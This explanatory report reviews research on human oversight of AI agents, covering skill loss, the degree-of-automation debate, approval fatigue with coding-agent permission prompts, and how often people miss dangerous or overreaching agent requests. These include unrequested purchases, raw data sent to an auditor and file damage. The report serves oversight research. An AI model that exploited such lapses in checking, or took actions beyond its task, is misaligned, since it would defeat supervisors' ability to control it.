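*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software developers had to write code with a programming library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The assistant group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

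The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs most when checking AI-written code. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it do the work, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners anyway.

Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies. But it covered a single short session with a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether the developers would have closed it during a month on the job. It also measured people's failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of one they already had.

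### Taking over a project

Suppose the supervisor of the invented software team hasn't built a schedule by hand for three weeks. On Wednesday the payment component is late, the agent's new plan contradicts an email it sent to the client, and the supervisor switches the agent off. The supervisor then has to find out three things before Friday.

| Question | What the records show | What they may leave out |
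|---|---|---|
| Why did the component slip? | The old and new dates, and when they changed | That the developer was waiting for an answer from another team |
| Who was promised what? | The emails the agent sent | What a salesperson told the client on the phone, based on the agent's dates |
| Which commitments can the team still undo? | Which tasks and dates the supervisor can change back | That the client has already booked a launch event |

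A supervisor who had built the schedule would already know some of this from talking to the team. One who only approved the agent's plans has to ask all these questions at once, when everyone else is busy too.

How long a supervisor has been away matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose the agent changes the schedule five times a day and sends clients three emails a day. After 15 working days, there are 75 schedule changes and 45 emails. Most of the schedule changes no longer matter because later ones have replaced them, and the supervisor can read the current plan in the tracker. But a later email doesn't always replace a promise made in an earlier one, so any of the 45 might contain a date that a client is relying on. Reading them all takes 3 hours at 4 minutes each. A supervisor who last caught up three working days ago would need 36 minutes to read 9 emails.

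Reading everything would still not restore a supervisor's lost skill. An experienced planner knows that one developer's "nearly done" means another week, and that testing always takes longer than the team expects. Someone who has only ever approved the agent's schedules may have all the facts and still choose a date the team can't meet.

Nobody appears to have measured any of this for supervisors of project agents. The best-supported claim is that people can understand a situation less well when they approve decisions than when they make them, though the game with the boxes showed that this depends on the task. The evidence for an effect on recovery comes from simulations in which people had seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a project supervisor may have days and can ask colleagues for help. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on coding agents that describes developers as "cognitively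 distant from the code they must review". That research is closer to project work, but it doesn't show how long a takeover takes. The claim that supervisors will lose their planning skills is the most speculative, because the evidence for it comes from studies of people spotting growths on a video and learning a programming library.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving the same broken project to supervisors who had built its schedule and to others who had only approved it, then timing how long each took to find a workable date. To distinguish out-of-date knowledge from a lack of skill, they could let some of the approvers spend half a day with the records and the team before starting. If these approvers then did as well as the supervisors who had built the schedule, they had lacked only up-to-date knowledge. If they were still slower, or chose worse dates, they probably lacked the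 skill as well.

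## Whether more automation means worse recovery from failure

A team usually decides on a small increase in automation, such as whether an agent that already forecasts delays should also decide what to do about them, rather than choosing between a supervisor who builds the whole schedule and one who only approves it. The *lumberjack hypothesis* predicts that each increase in the degree of automation, meaning a higher level, a later stage or both, improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the observation that taller trees fall harder.

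Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is short for degree of automation), gave the example of software that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient's body. With highly automated guidance, surgeons should work faster, more accurately and with less effort than with simpler guidance. If the guidance makes a mistake, they should do worse than those using the simpler kind. The proposed explanation is that people spend the attention that automation frees on other work, and so lose situation awareness.

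### What 18 experiments showed

Wickens and colleagues had tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied in performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings match, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

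Suppose an experiment compares three settings of an agent, and people take 10, 12 and 20 minutes to recover from a failure as automation increases. Only the third setting differs significantly from the others. The formula is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(all pairs × pairs not tied on performance)

Of the three pairs, one is a tie, and in the other two the more automated setting has the worse recovery, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −.82. The method measures how consistently performance changes with automation, but not by how much, so tau would still be −.82 if recovery in the third setting took an hour instead of 20 minutes. In an experiment with only two settings, any significant difference counts as +1 or −1, however small, and anything else counts as 0.

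The meta-analysis averaged these values across experiments. It measured recovery by *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well people do a task by hand after the automation that did it has failed.

| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 positive, 1 negative, 3 zero |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 negative, 1 positive, 3 zero or nearly zero |
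| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 negative, 2 positive, 4 zero |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | 6 negative, 2 positive, 4 zero |

The benefit to routine performance is fairly solid. The costs are less certain, partly because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is legitimate when the hypothesis names a direction in advance. But on an ordinary two-tailed test, the p-value for return-to-manual performance would rise from .03 to about .06, above the usual threshold of .05, and the p-value for situation awareness would rise from about .05 to about .10.

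The researchers concluded that every increase in automation seems to bring some extra risk. Before the analysis, they had considered that recovery from failure might not worsen until automation reached some fairly high degree, which would let a team automate up to that point without added risk, but they found no such point. This counts against the advice that medium automation is best, which Endsley and Kiris's experiment had encouraged. However, nine experiments coded as ranks probably could not have located a safe point even if there was one.

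### The step from analysing to choosing

After seeing the main results of the meta-analysis, the researchers looked separately at the six experiments in which one condition automated only the gathering or analysis of information and another also automated the selection of an action. In this group, the mean correlation with routine performance rose to +.68 and the mean correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −.90.

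Their explanation draws on the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves. Someone who has to choose an action must first work through the situation, and still understands it when the automation fails. In the replanning case, an agent might show that the payment component is late and will delay testing, then leave the decision to the supervisor. To decide between moving the release and dropping the component, the supervisor has to think about what the client needs and who is free next week. If the agent recommends moving the release to Monday, the supervisor can approve the plan without thinking about either.

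The correlation of −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments. The table of individual results shows that the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. One of the two is the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with a tau of −.82. The other, with a tau of −1, is from Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. This isn't improper, but it means no independent laboratory contributed to the figure.

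The first of the two results is also weaker than its tau suggests, because the ranking method kept the result's direction and discarded its size. The only sign of lost skill was that one group controlled the oxygen level slightly less well, which Manzey and colleagues called weak evidence. That group's aid had both chosen the repairs and carried them out, so the loss could have come from no longer doing the repairs by hand rather than from no longer choosing them.

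These two experiments also have a large influence on the main result. Without them, the mean tau for return-to-manual performance in the other seven experiments is only −.17, half the published figure. The +.68 for routine performance has a broader basis because all six experiments measured it. (The six values in the table average +.74, so there may be a small slip in the published number, but the direction is clear either way.)

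The boundary is a reasonable idea with a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it comes from two experiments, so it should be treated as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about skilled people in complex jobs. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Two used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future task that only partly overlapped with their expertise. One used air traffic controllers, and one used airline pilots.

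The pilots' experiment didn't measure return-to-manual performance, so the only evidence on how professionals recover comes from the controllers, whose tau was zero. A single experiment can't establish the meta-analysis's claim that participants' expertise made no difference to the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the findings might hold for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours.

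Although the tau was zero, the controllers may not have recovered equally well. The engineer Mica Endsley later pointed out that the 20 controllers tended to do worse with an aid that had become unreliable than by hand, although the difference was not significant (p = .14). Results in two of the other non-student experiments also leaned towards the hypothesis, but one had only six participants and the other had only three for each degree of automation.

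*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. This fits the idea that making the final decision keeps people engaged, but the automation was working during the task, so the result doesn't show how pilots recover when it fails.

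### Nuclear operators and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had better data than most for testing professionals, because researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had run realistic nuclear simulations since the 1990s. Their paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined four of these older studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers flagged 17 of 144 cases as probable examples of operators being out of the loop. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected fall in performance was absent.

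A 2002 experiment compared degrees of automation in a computer system that guides operators through written procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient, and the researchers found no effect on failure handling, situation awareness or workload. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and using the system was optional.

A second experiment from the same year avoided these problems. It became the centre of the dispute when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Each crew used the procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

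The crew began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, 16 small pilot valves opened and closed, and one failed, which left a larger relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The operators were supposed to stop the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve. The experimenters then introduced another disturbance and later an automatic reactor shutdown, and the stuck valve caused trouble again each time.

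Under the lumberjack hypothesis, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse, known less about the plant and had less work to do. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the hypothesis to complex work.

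### Objections to the experiment

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professionals but argued that the experiment was not a proper test. One objection concerned statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. An experiment that compares two settings across just eight crews will reliably detect a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation. Automation could therefore have seriously slowed the crews' response without the experiment showing it.

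Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They accepted that statistical power may have been low for response time and task performance, so they repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios. This raised the power to 94% by their calculation, and there was still no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is a good answer, but power depends on how large an effect the researchers are looking for. The second analysis makes a large effect in this simulator unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that effects outside the laboratory are trivially small.

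The researchers had a weaker defence of their measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight readings, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, a project supervisor may know that the release date is important but not which date the agent has promised. Endsley added that the operators gave their ratings after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong.

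Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had occupied the crews throughout the scenario, so they did not have to reconstruct an isolated event from memory. They also noted that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for plants like these, and that the meta-analysis had itself counted indirect signs, such as missed errors, as a loss of awareness. The last point is fair, but a loose measure in the meta-analysis doesn't make this one better. The reported rise is weak evidence that the crews understood the plant better with more automation.

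The operators, however, reported more trouble with being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the system when there was more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the hypothesis most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators might have been unused to the system, disliked it or picked up on what the experimenters expected. Both the ratings and the performance data could be right, since people can feel less in control and still cope. Such complaints would give a company introducing an agent reason to look for a problem, but would not prove that one exists.

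The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show the whole trade-off. This matters less here because the dispute is about whether more automation worsens recovery from failure, and an experiment can test that without measuring the benefit to routine performance.

### What counts as a failure

The remaining objection was that the automation in the experiment had not failed. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues said a real test needed the procedure system to disappear or make a mistake, such as recommending a wrong step. A more automated system that helps with faults and never fails might well improve how people handle them, so finding no harm would be unsurprising.

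In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued in response that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly, as the sudden and unexplained loss of an automatic function, or too broadly, as anything the automation does that its operator didn't expect. Drawing on aviation accidents, they proposed several kinds of failure. The examples in the right-hand column apply three of them to project agents.

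| Kind of failure | In a plant or aircraft | With a project agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses power or has a programming error | The agent's service goes down on the day of a release |
| Systemic | A faulty sensor leads working automation to do the wrong thing | The tracker shows two days of work left when there are two weeks, and the agent plans for two days |
| Breakdown in interaction | The automation enters a mode that its operator doesn't know about | An administrator has turned off approval for small date changes, and the supervisor still expects to be asked |

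The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why systemic failures matter. In both, false sensor data triggered an automatic system that had a great deal of control over the aircraft. A designer could say the system worked as designed, but it had failed from the pilots' point of view.

The journal published 15 commentaries on the paper. In one, Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this issue and accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many real failures. Endsley sided with Wickens on the other four objections and added new ones. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so crews may have expected one after the first. They also worked through a checklist, which Endsley considered less likely to put people out of the loop than continuous control or work with competing tasks.

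According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the crews had other work to do, because they had to watch the whole plant and deal with several problems at once. The crews also didn't simply learn the answer, since some found the block valve, some tried less useful approaches and others never solved the problem. The extra work addresses the claim that there were no competing tasks, but the mixed results don't fully settle whether the crews were surprised, because a crew can expect a fault and still not know how to fix it.

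The two sides also disagreed about how much a negative result should count. Endsley held that the hypothesis is probabilistic, meaning that more automation makes trouble after a failure more likely but some experiments will not show it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the hypothesis, as originally stated, applies to all automation, and that anyone who thinks it depends on the task or the display should restate it with those conditions. They are right that a hypothesis makes no prediction if every negative result can be explained away, but a single experiment with eight crews is not enough to reject this one.

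Endsley's other evidence was a list of 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation. In 58% of them, pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The list shows that the problem affects pilots as well as students in laboratories. It doesn't show that more automation makes the problem worse, because it leaves out flights on which pilots recovered without an incident and doesn't compare aircraft with more and less automation.

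Endsley also objected that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed, and Skraaning has begun to collect the evidence. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a small simulator in which operators work alone and face systemic failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other. A conference programme from IFE (2025), the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden research, lists a second experiment in the series. Few others have studied such failures. Two of the commentators sorted 93 failures from experiments on automated driving and found only two studies with systemic ones.

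For project agents, the definition affects which research applies. The return-to-manual results in the meta-analysis come from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to take over. That resembles an agent whose service goes down more than one that keeps working and confidently proposes a release date based on an out-of-date tracker. In the second case, the supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong, and a supervisor who rebuilds plans quickly may be no better at that.

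People other than the supervisor may be the first to notice an agent's mistake. Cooke argued in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers should study how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, not only how one operator does. A developer who receives an impossible deadline from an agent will probably object, even if the supervisor approved it. An experiment that tests only supervisors would miss that objection.

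### Predictions for project supervisors

Experienced project managers have more in common with the nuclear operators than with the students. They know the work well, and its problems develop over hours or days. But a nuclear crew has three people who can correct one another, and their licence requires training. Most project supervisors work alone and have never practised taking over from a failed agent. They also have many competing tasks, the condition in which Endsley expected automation to do harm. The negative result from the simulator is therefore only mildly reassuring.

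A more automated agent will probably make routine project work easier, but it may make recovery from failure harder. No study shows how much harder recovery becomes for experts, and the effect could be close to zero.

Recovery from failure should worsen most when the agent moves from analysing to choosing actions. In the four working modes of Assalaarachchi and colleagues, this happens between human-AI collaborative mode, where the agent makes suggestions to the team, and supervised-AI mode, where it prepares an action for the supervisor to approve. Moving from supervised to guided mode, where the supervisor reviews the outcome afterwards, should matter less for recovery because the supervisor has already stopped choosing the action.

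The invented figures below show three possible results of an experiment in which researchers switch the agent off and time how long supervisors take to produce a workable plan.

| If this is true | AI-assisted | Collaborative | Supervised | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation has no effect on recovery | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Each increase adds a similar cost | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours |
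| The main cost comes when the agent starts to choose | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 6.5 hours |

The comparison would work only if all the supervisors had the same project. Assalaarachchi and colleagues intended the modes for different tasks, and someone who normally uses collaborative mode for sprint planning and supervised mode for emails will take different times to recover from each. Researchers would also need a second version in which the agent stays on and proposes a plan based on wrong data, because the two kinds of failure may produce different patterns.

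The location of the boundary is uncertain. The meta-analysis put it where automation begins to support the selection of an action, and a recommendation counts as support. On a strict reading, an agent in AI-assisted or collaborative mode has already crossed that boundary when it suggests what to do. The prediction above assumes that a suggestion leaves most of the choice to people, but that a finished proposal with an "approve" button does not. If supervisors in collaborative mode accept the agent's first suggestion without considering others, the loss should appear in that mode instead.

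Even if the prediction is right, the team may still be right to let the agent choose. Suppose that doing so saves half an hour a day and adds 15 hours to the recovery from each serious failure. The change saves time overall if such failures are more than 30 working days apart. At one failure a year, the team would save far more time than it lost, which would make the change worthwhile unless those 15 hours fell just before a release that the client could not postpone.

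## What happens to approval prompts as users gain experience

With an approval prompt, the agent asks for permission before it takes a particular action, so the supervisor can prevent damage instead of having to recover from it. But this works only if the supervisor examines the action before approving it. If people check less after a run of good results, we would expect them to read prompts less closely as they gain experience, or to switch them off.

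Nobody appears to have published records of what happens to project agents' approval prompts as users gain experience. The best substitute is evidence from coding agents, which write and run software and have asked many people for permission.

### Records from a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent by default asked users to approve each action, but they could change the settings to let it run without any approvals. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

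| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn took about 45 seconds. The rise in auto-approval fits the prediction. The rise in interruptions is harder to reconcile with it, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

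The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions help only when the agent detects a problem, and an agent that promises a client Friday delivery based on an outdated tracker may not detect one.

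### Fading vigilance or a change of method

Anthropic interpreted the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) lends this some support. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight, little of which a log of approvals would record: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards.

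The other interpretation is that users become less vigilant, turning off the prompts because they are tedious and nothing has gone wrong lately, and then watching the agent only occasionally. Mitchell and colleagues lean toward this view, describing users who approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent going and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train later models on users' responses.

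For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked. Relaxing about harmless requests while staying alert to dangerous ones is a sensible use of attention. However, the results are self-reported, and people who no longer notice dangerous requests can't report missing them.

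The higher interruption rate is weak evidence that users are watching more closely, because many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a fault. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by cause, it found that users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

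The interruption rate also leaves out objections that users make at approval prompts. Suppose a user must approve five actions per turn and has an independent 7% chance of rejecting each one. That user objects at least once in 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, of turns. If the user then turns on auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, recorded interruptions rise even though the user objects in far fewer turns. A turn without prompts may also contain more actions, so interruptions per action could fall while interruptions per turn rise.

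### What else changes with experience

Claude Code users all started with manual approval because it was the default. Some may have wanted auto-approval all along but taken a while to turn it on, which would look like growing trust.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Anthropic noted that such tasks need more human input, which would raise the interruption rate. Harder tasks also have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. In a separate sample of agents built by its customers, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. More ambitious work could therefore produce both trends even if people supervised just as carefully as before.

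The rise in auto-approval could also reflect which users stay. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who disliked the agent's mistakes had probably stopped using it or used it less. Even if nobody changed their setting, auto-approval would rise from 20% to 40% if people who auto-approved were 2.7 times as likely as others to reach 750 sessions.

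The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the drop in interventions doesn't show that the staff had become inattentive.

Later figures don't show how users' approval habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, but did not break this down by experience. From August 2026, Anthropic also made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several plans. The reviewer is a separate model that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, so a user who has approved nothing by hand since then may have just kept the default. Another Anthropic report covers about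 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, which is fewer than two sessions each on average and too few to follow how individuals change.

Three kinds of data would help to separate the two interpretations:

| Data | If vigilance fades | If people change their method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that the same users stop, month by month | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| What users interrupt | Mostly delays and obvious errors | Risky actions, including some that look routine |
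| What users open while the agent runs without prompts | Very little | The files or schedule behind the agent's summary |

A company could remove much of the confounding by randomly assigning each new user a default setting and giving them all the same tasks. It would also have to track users who left.

### What a 93% approval rate can hide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It links constant prompting to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The August announcement put the rate at 97% and said a rate that high suggests many people click by reflex.

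They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. Consider 1,000 prompts, of which 10 would let the agent do something harmful. All three of these supervisors approve 930:

| Supervisor | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| Catches half | 5 | 65 | 93% |
| Catches none | 0 | 70 | 93% |

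A perfect supervisor, who rejected the 10 harmful requests and nothing else, would approve 99%. The general formula uses *p*, *c* and *d* as before, for the chance of a fault, the share of items checked and the share of faults that a check finds. With *f* as the share of harmless requests that the supervisor rejects,

approval rate = 1 − *p* × *c* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

When *p* is 1%, going from catching every harmful request to catching none raises the approval rate by only one percentage point. Anthropic's two published figures differ by four points, and a small change in how often people reject harmless requests could account for the entire difference.

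Harmful requests may really be this rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and rejected 7. If its judgements were about right, a fully attentive person would have approved about 99% of these requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approved.

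Another Anthropic figure is better evidence of reflexive clicking. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't say yes to everything. But plans are also easier to disagree with, because there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job and few reasons to refuse a routine command.

An approval rate also omits users who bypass the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues described users who gave the agent full access, and others who wrote broad rules that allowed any command beginning with the name of a common programming language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information, with some cases in both groups. The reports don't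 show that prompts would have prevented the damage in the 80 cases, because users might have approved the same actions by hand.

### How many harmful requests people catch

To measure how well users check an agent's requests, researchers have to know which requests are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, went beyond those tasks.

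The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They clearly paid some attention to content, because only 20.6% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, while 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to the airport.

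Another 35 participants set rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group approved 66.8% of the overreach requests it saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every request, although approval fatigue would suggest that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. The comparison is imperfect because each person saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of this group later. The sessions, which averaged about 11 minutes, were also too short to test fatigue over weeks.

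Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones. (A redesigned prompt brought the second figure down to 24.2%.)

One of their examples shows how even a careful reader can miss a problem. A user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices. The prompt doesn't reveal this, so rereading it wouldn't help. The invented email that promised a client a feature for Friday posed the same problem.

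The rates from these experiments, applied to the 1,000 prompts above, give results much like real usage. Yan's participants would approve 93.6% of the prompts, including 4 of the 10 harmful requests. Participants in the other experiment would approve 91.3%, including 5 or 6 of the harmful requests.

In practice people may do much worse, because harmful requests are rarer. For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

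| Experiment | People who approved by hand | Bad requests each person saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 in a session | 14% |

The figure may be low because the dangerous command was rare, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and prompts. In the flight simulation, people whose software failed more often were no better at catching the failures, so frequency may matter less than this comparison suggests.

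Anthropic's experiment also gives the most direct evidence that checking declines. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they missed about 83% even early on, so most of the failure was present before they had much experience with the agent. Similarly, people in the flight simulation who had steady automation monitored it poorly from early on.

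The decline has several possible causes. The announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a software developer who commented on the results, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour but pointed out that the automated reviewer would still let 11% through.

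Even if the decline is real, it could come from tiredness rather than growing trust, as in the experiment with a single late failure. Researchers could bring the same testers back the next morning to see whether their checking had recovered.

### Whether watching works better

If people catch so few dangerous commands at a prompt, users who switch the prompts off may lose little protection. The case for moving from approving commands to monitoring the agent then depends on how well people watch and step in.

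In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. The agent's actions were recorded in advance, and participants could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

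Supervised agents avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Much of this advantage came from the agent itself, which in an earlier test without a supervisor had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, where a human decision mattered most, the average avoidance rate was 54% with supervision and 33% for people alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that supervision helped yet still failed nearly half the time.

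Participants were less aware of what they had avoided when supervising, saying they had noticed no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Many ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. Others looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. A project supervisor who follows an agent's activity log could similarly see every task the agent moves but miss one it forgot.

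Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with as large an improvement in how often people stopped those that still occurred. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed.

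People seem more willing to dispute an agent's plan than to stop the agent halfway through, which fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code. If the same is true of project work, a supervisor may prevent more trouble by questioning a release plan before the work starts than by watching the agent carry it out.

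## Whether supervisors find faults in finished work

In guided AI-autonomy mode, the supervisor reviews the work only after it is done, so the mode protects the team only if people can find faults in work that looks complete. The best evidence comes from programming, because researchers can plant a fault in code and know whether someone has fixed it.

### An experiment with planted faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks, such as totalling each member's charges and refunds. The agent wrote the code, which then had to pass a set of automatic checks. Before handing the code over, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

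Each participant saw three kinds of output, twice each:

- Correct code, which passed the checks.
- Code with a silent fault, which also passed.
- Code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed, and then did three more.

They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks.

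| Task | Silent fault | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes that should stay separate | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
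| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

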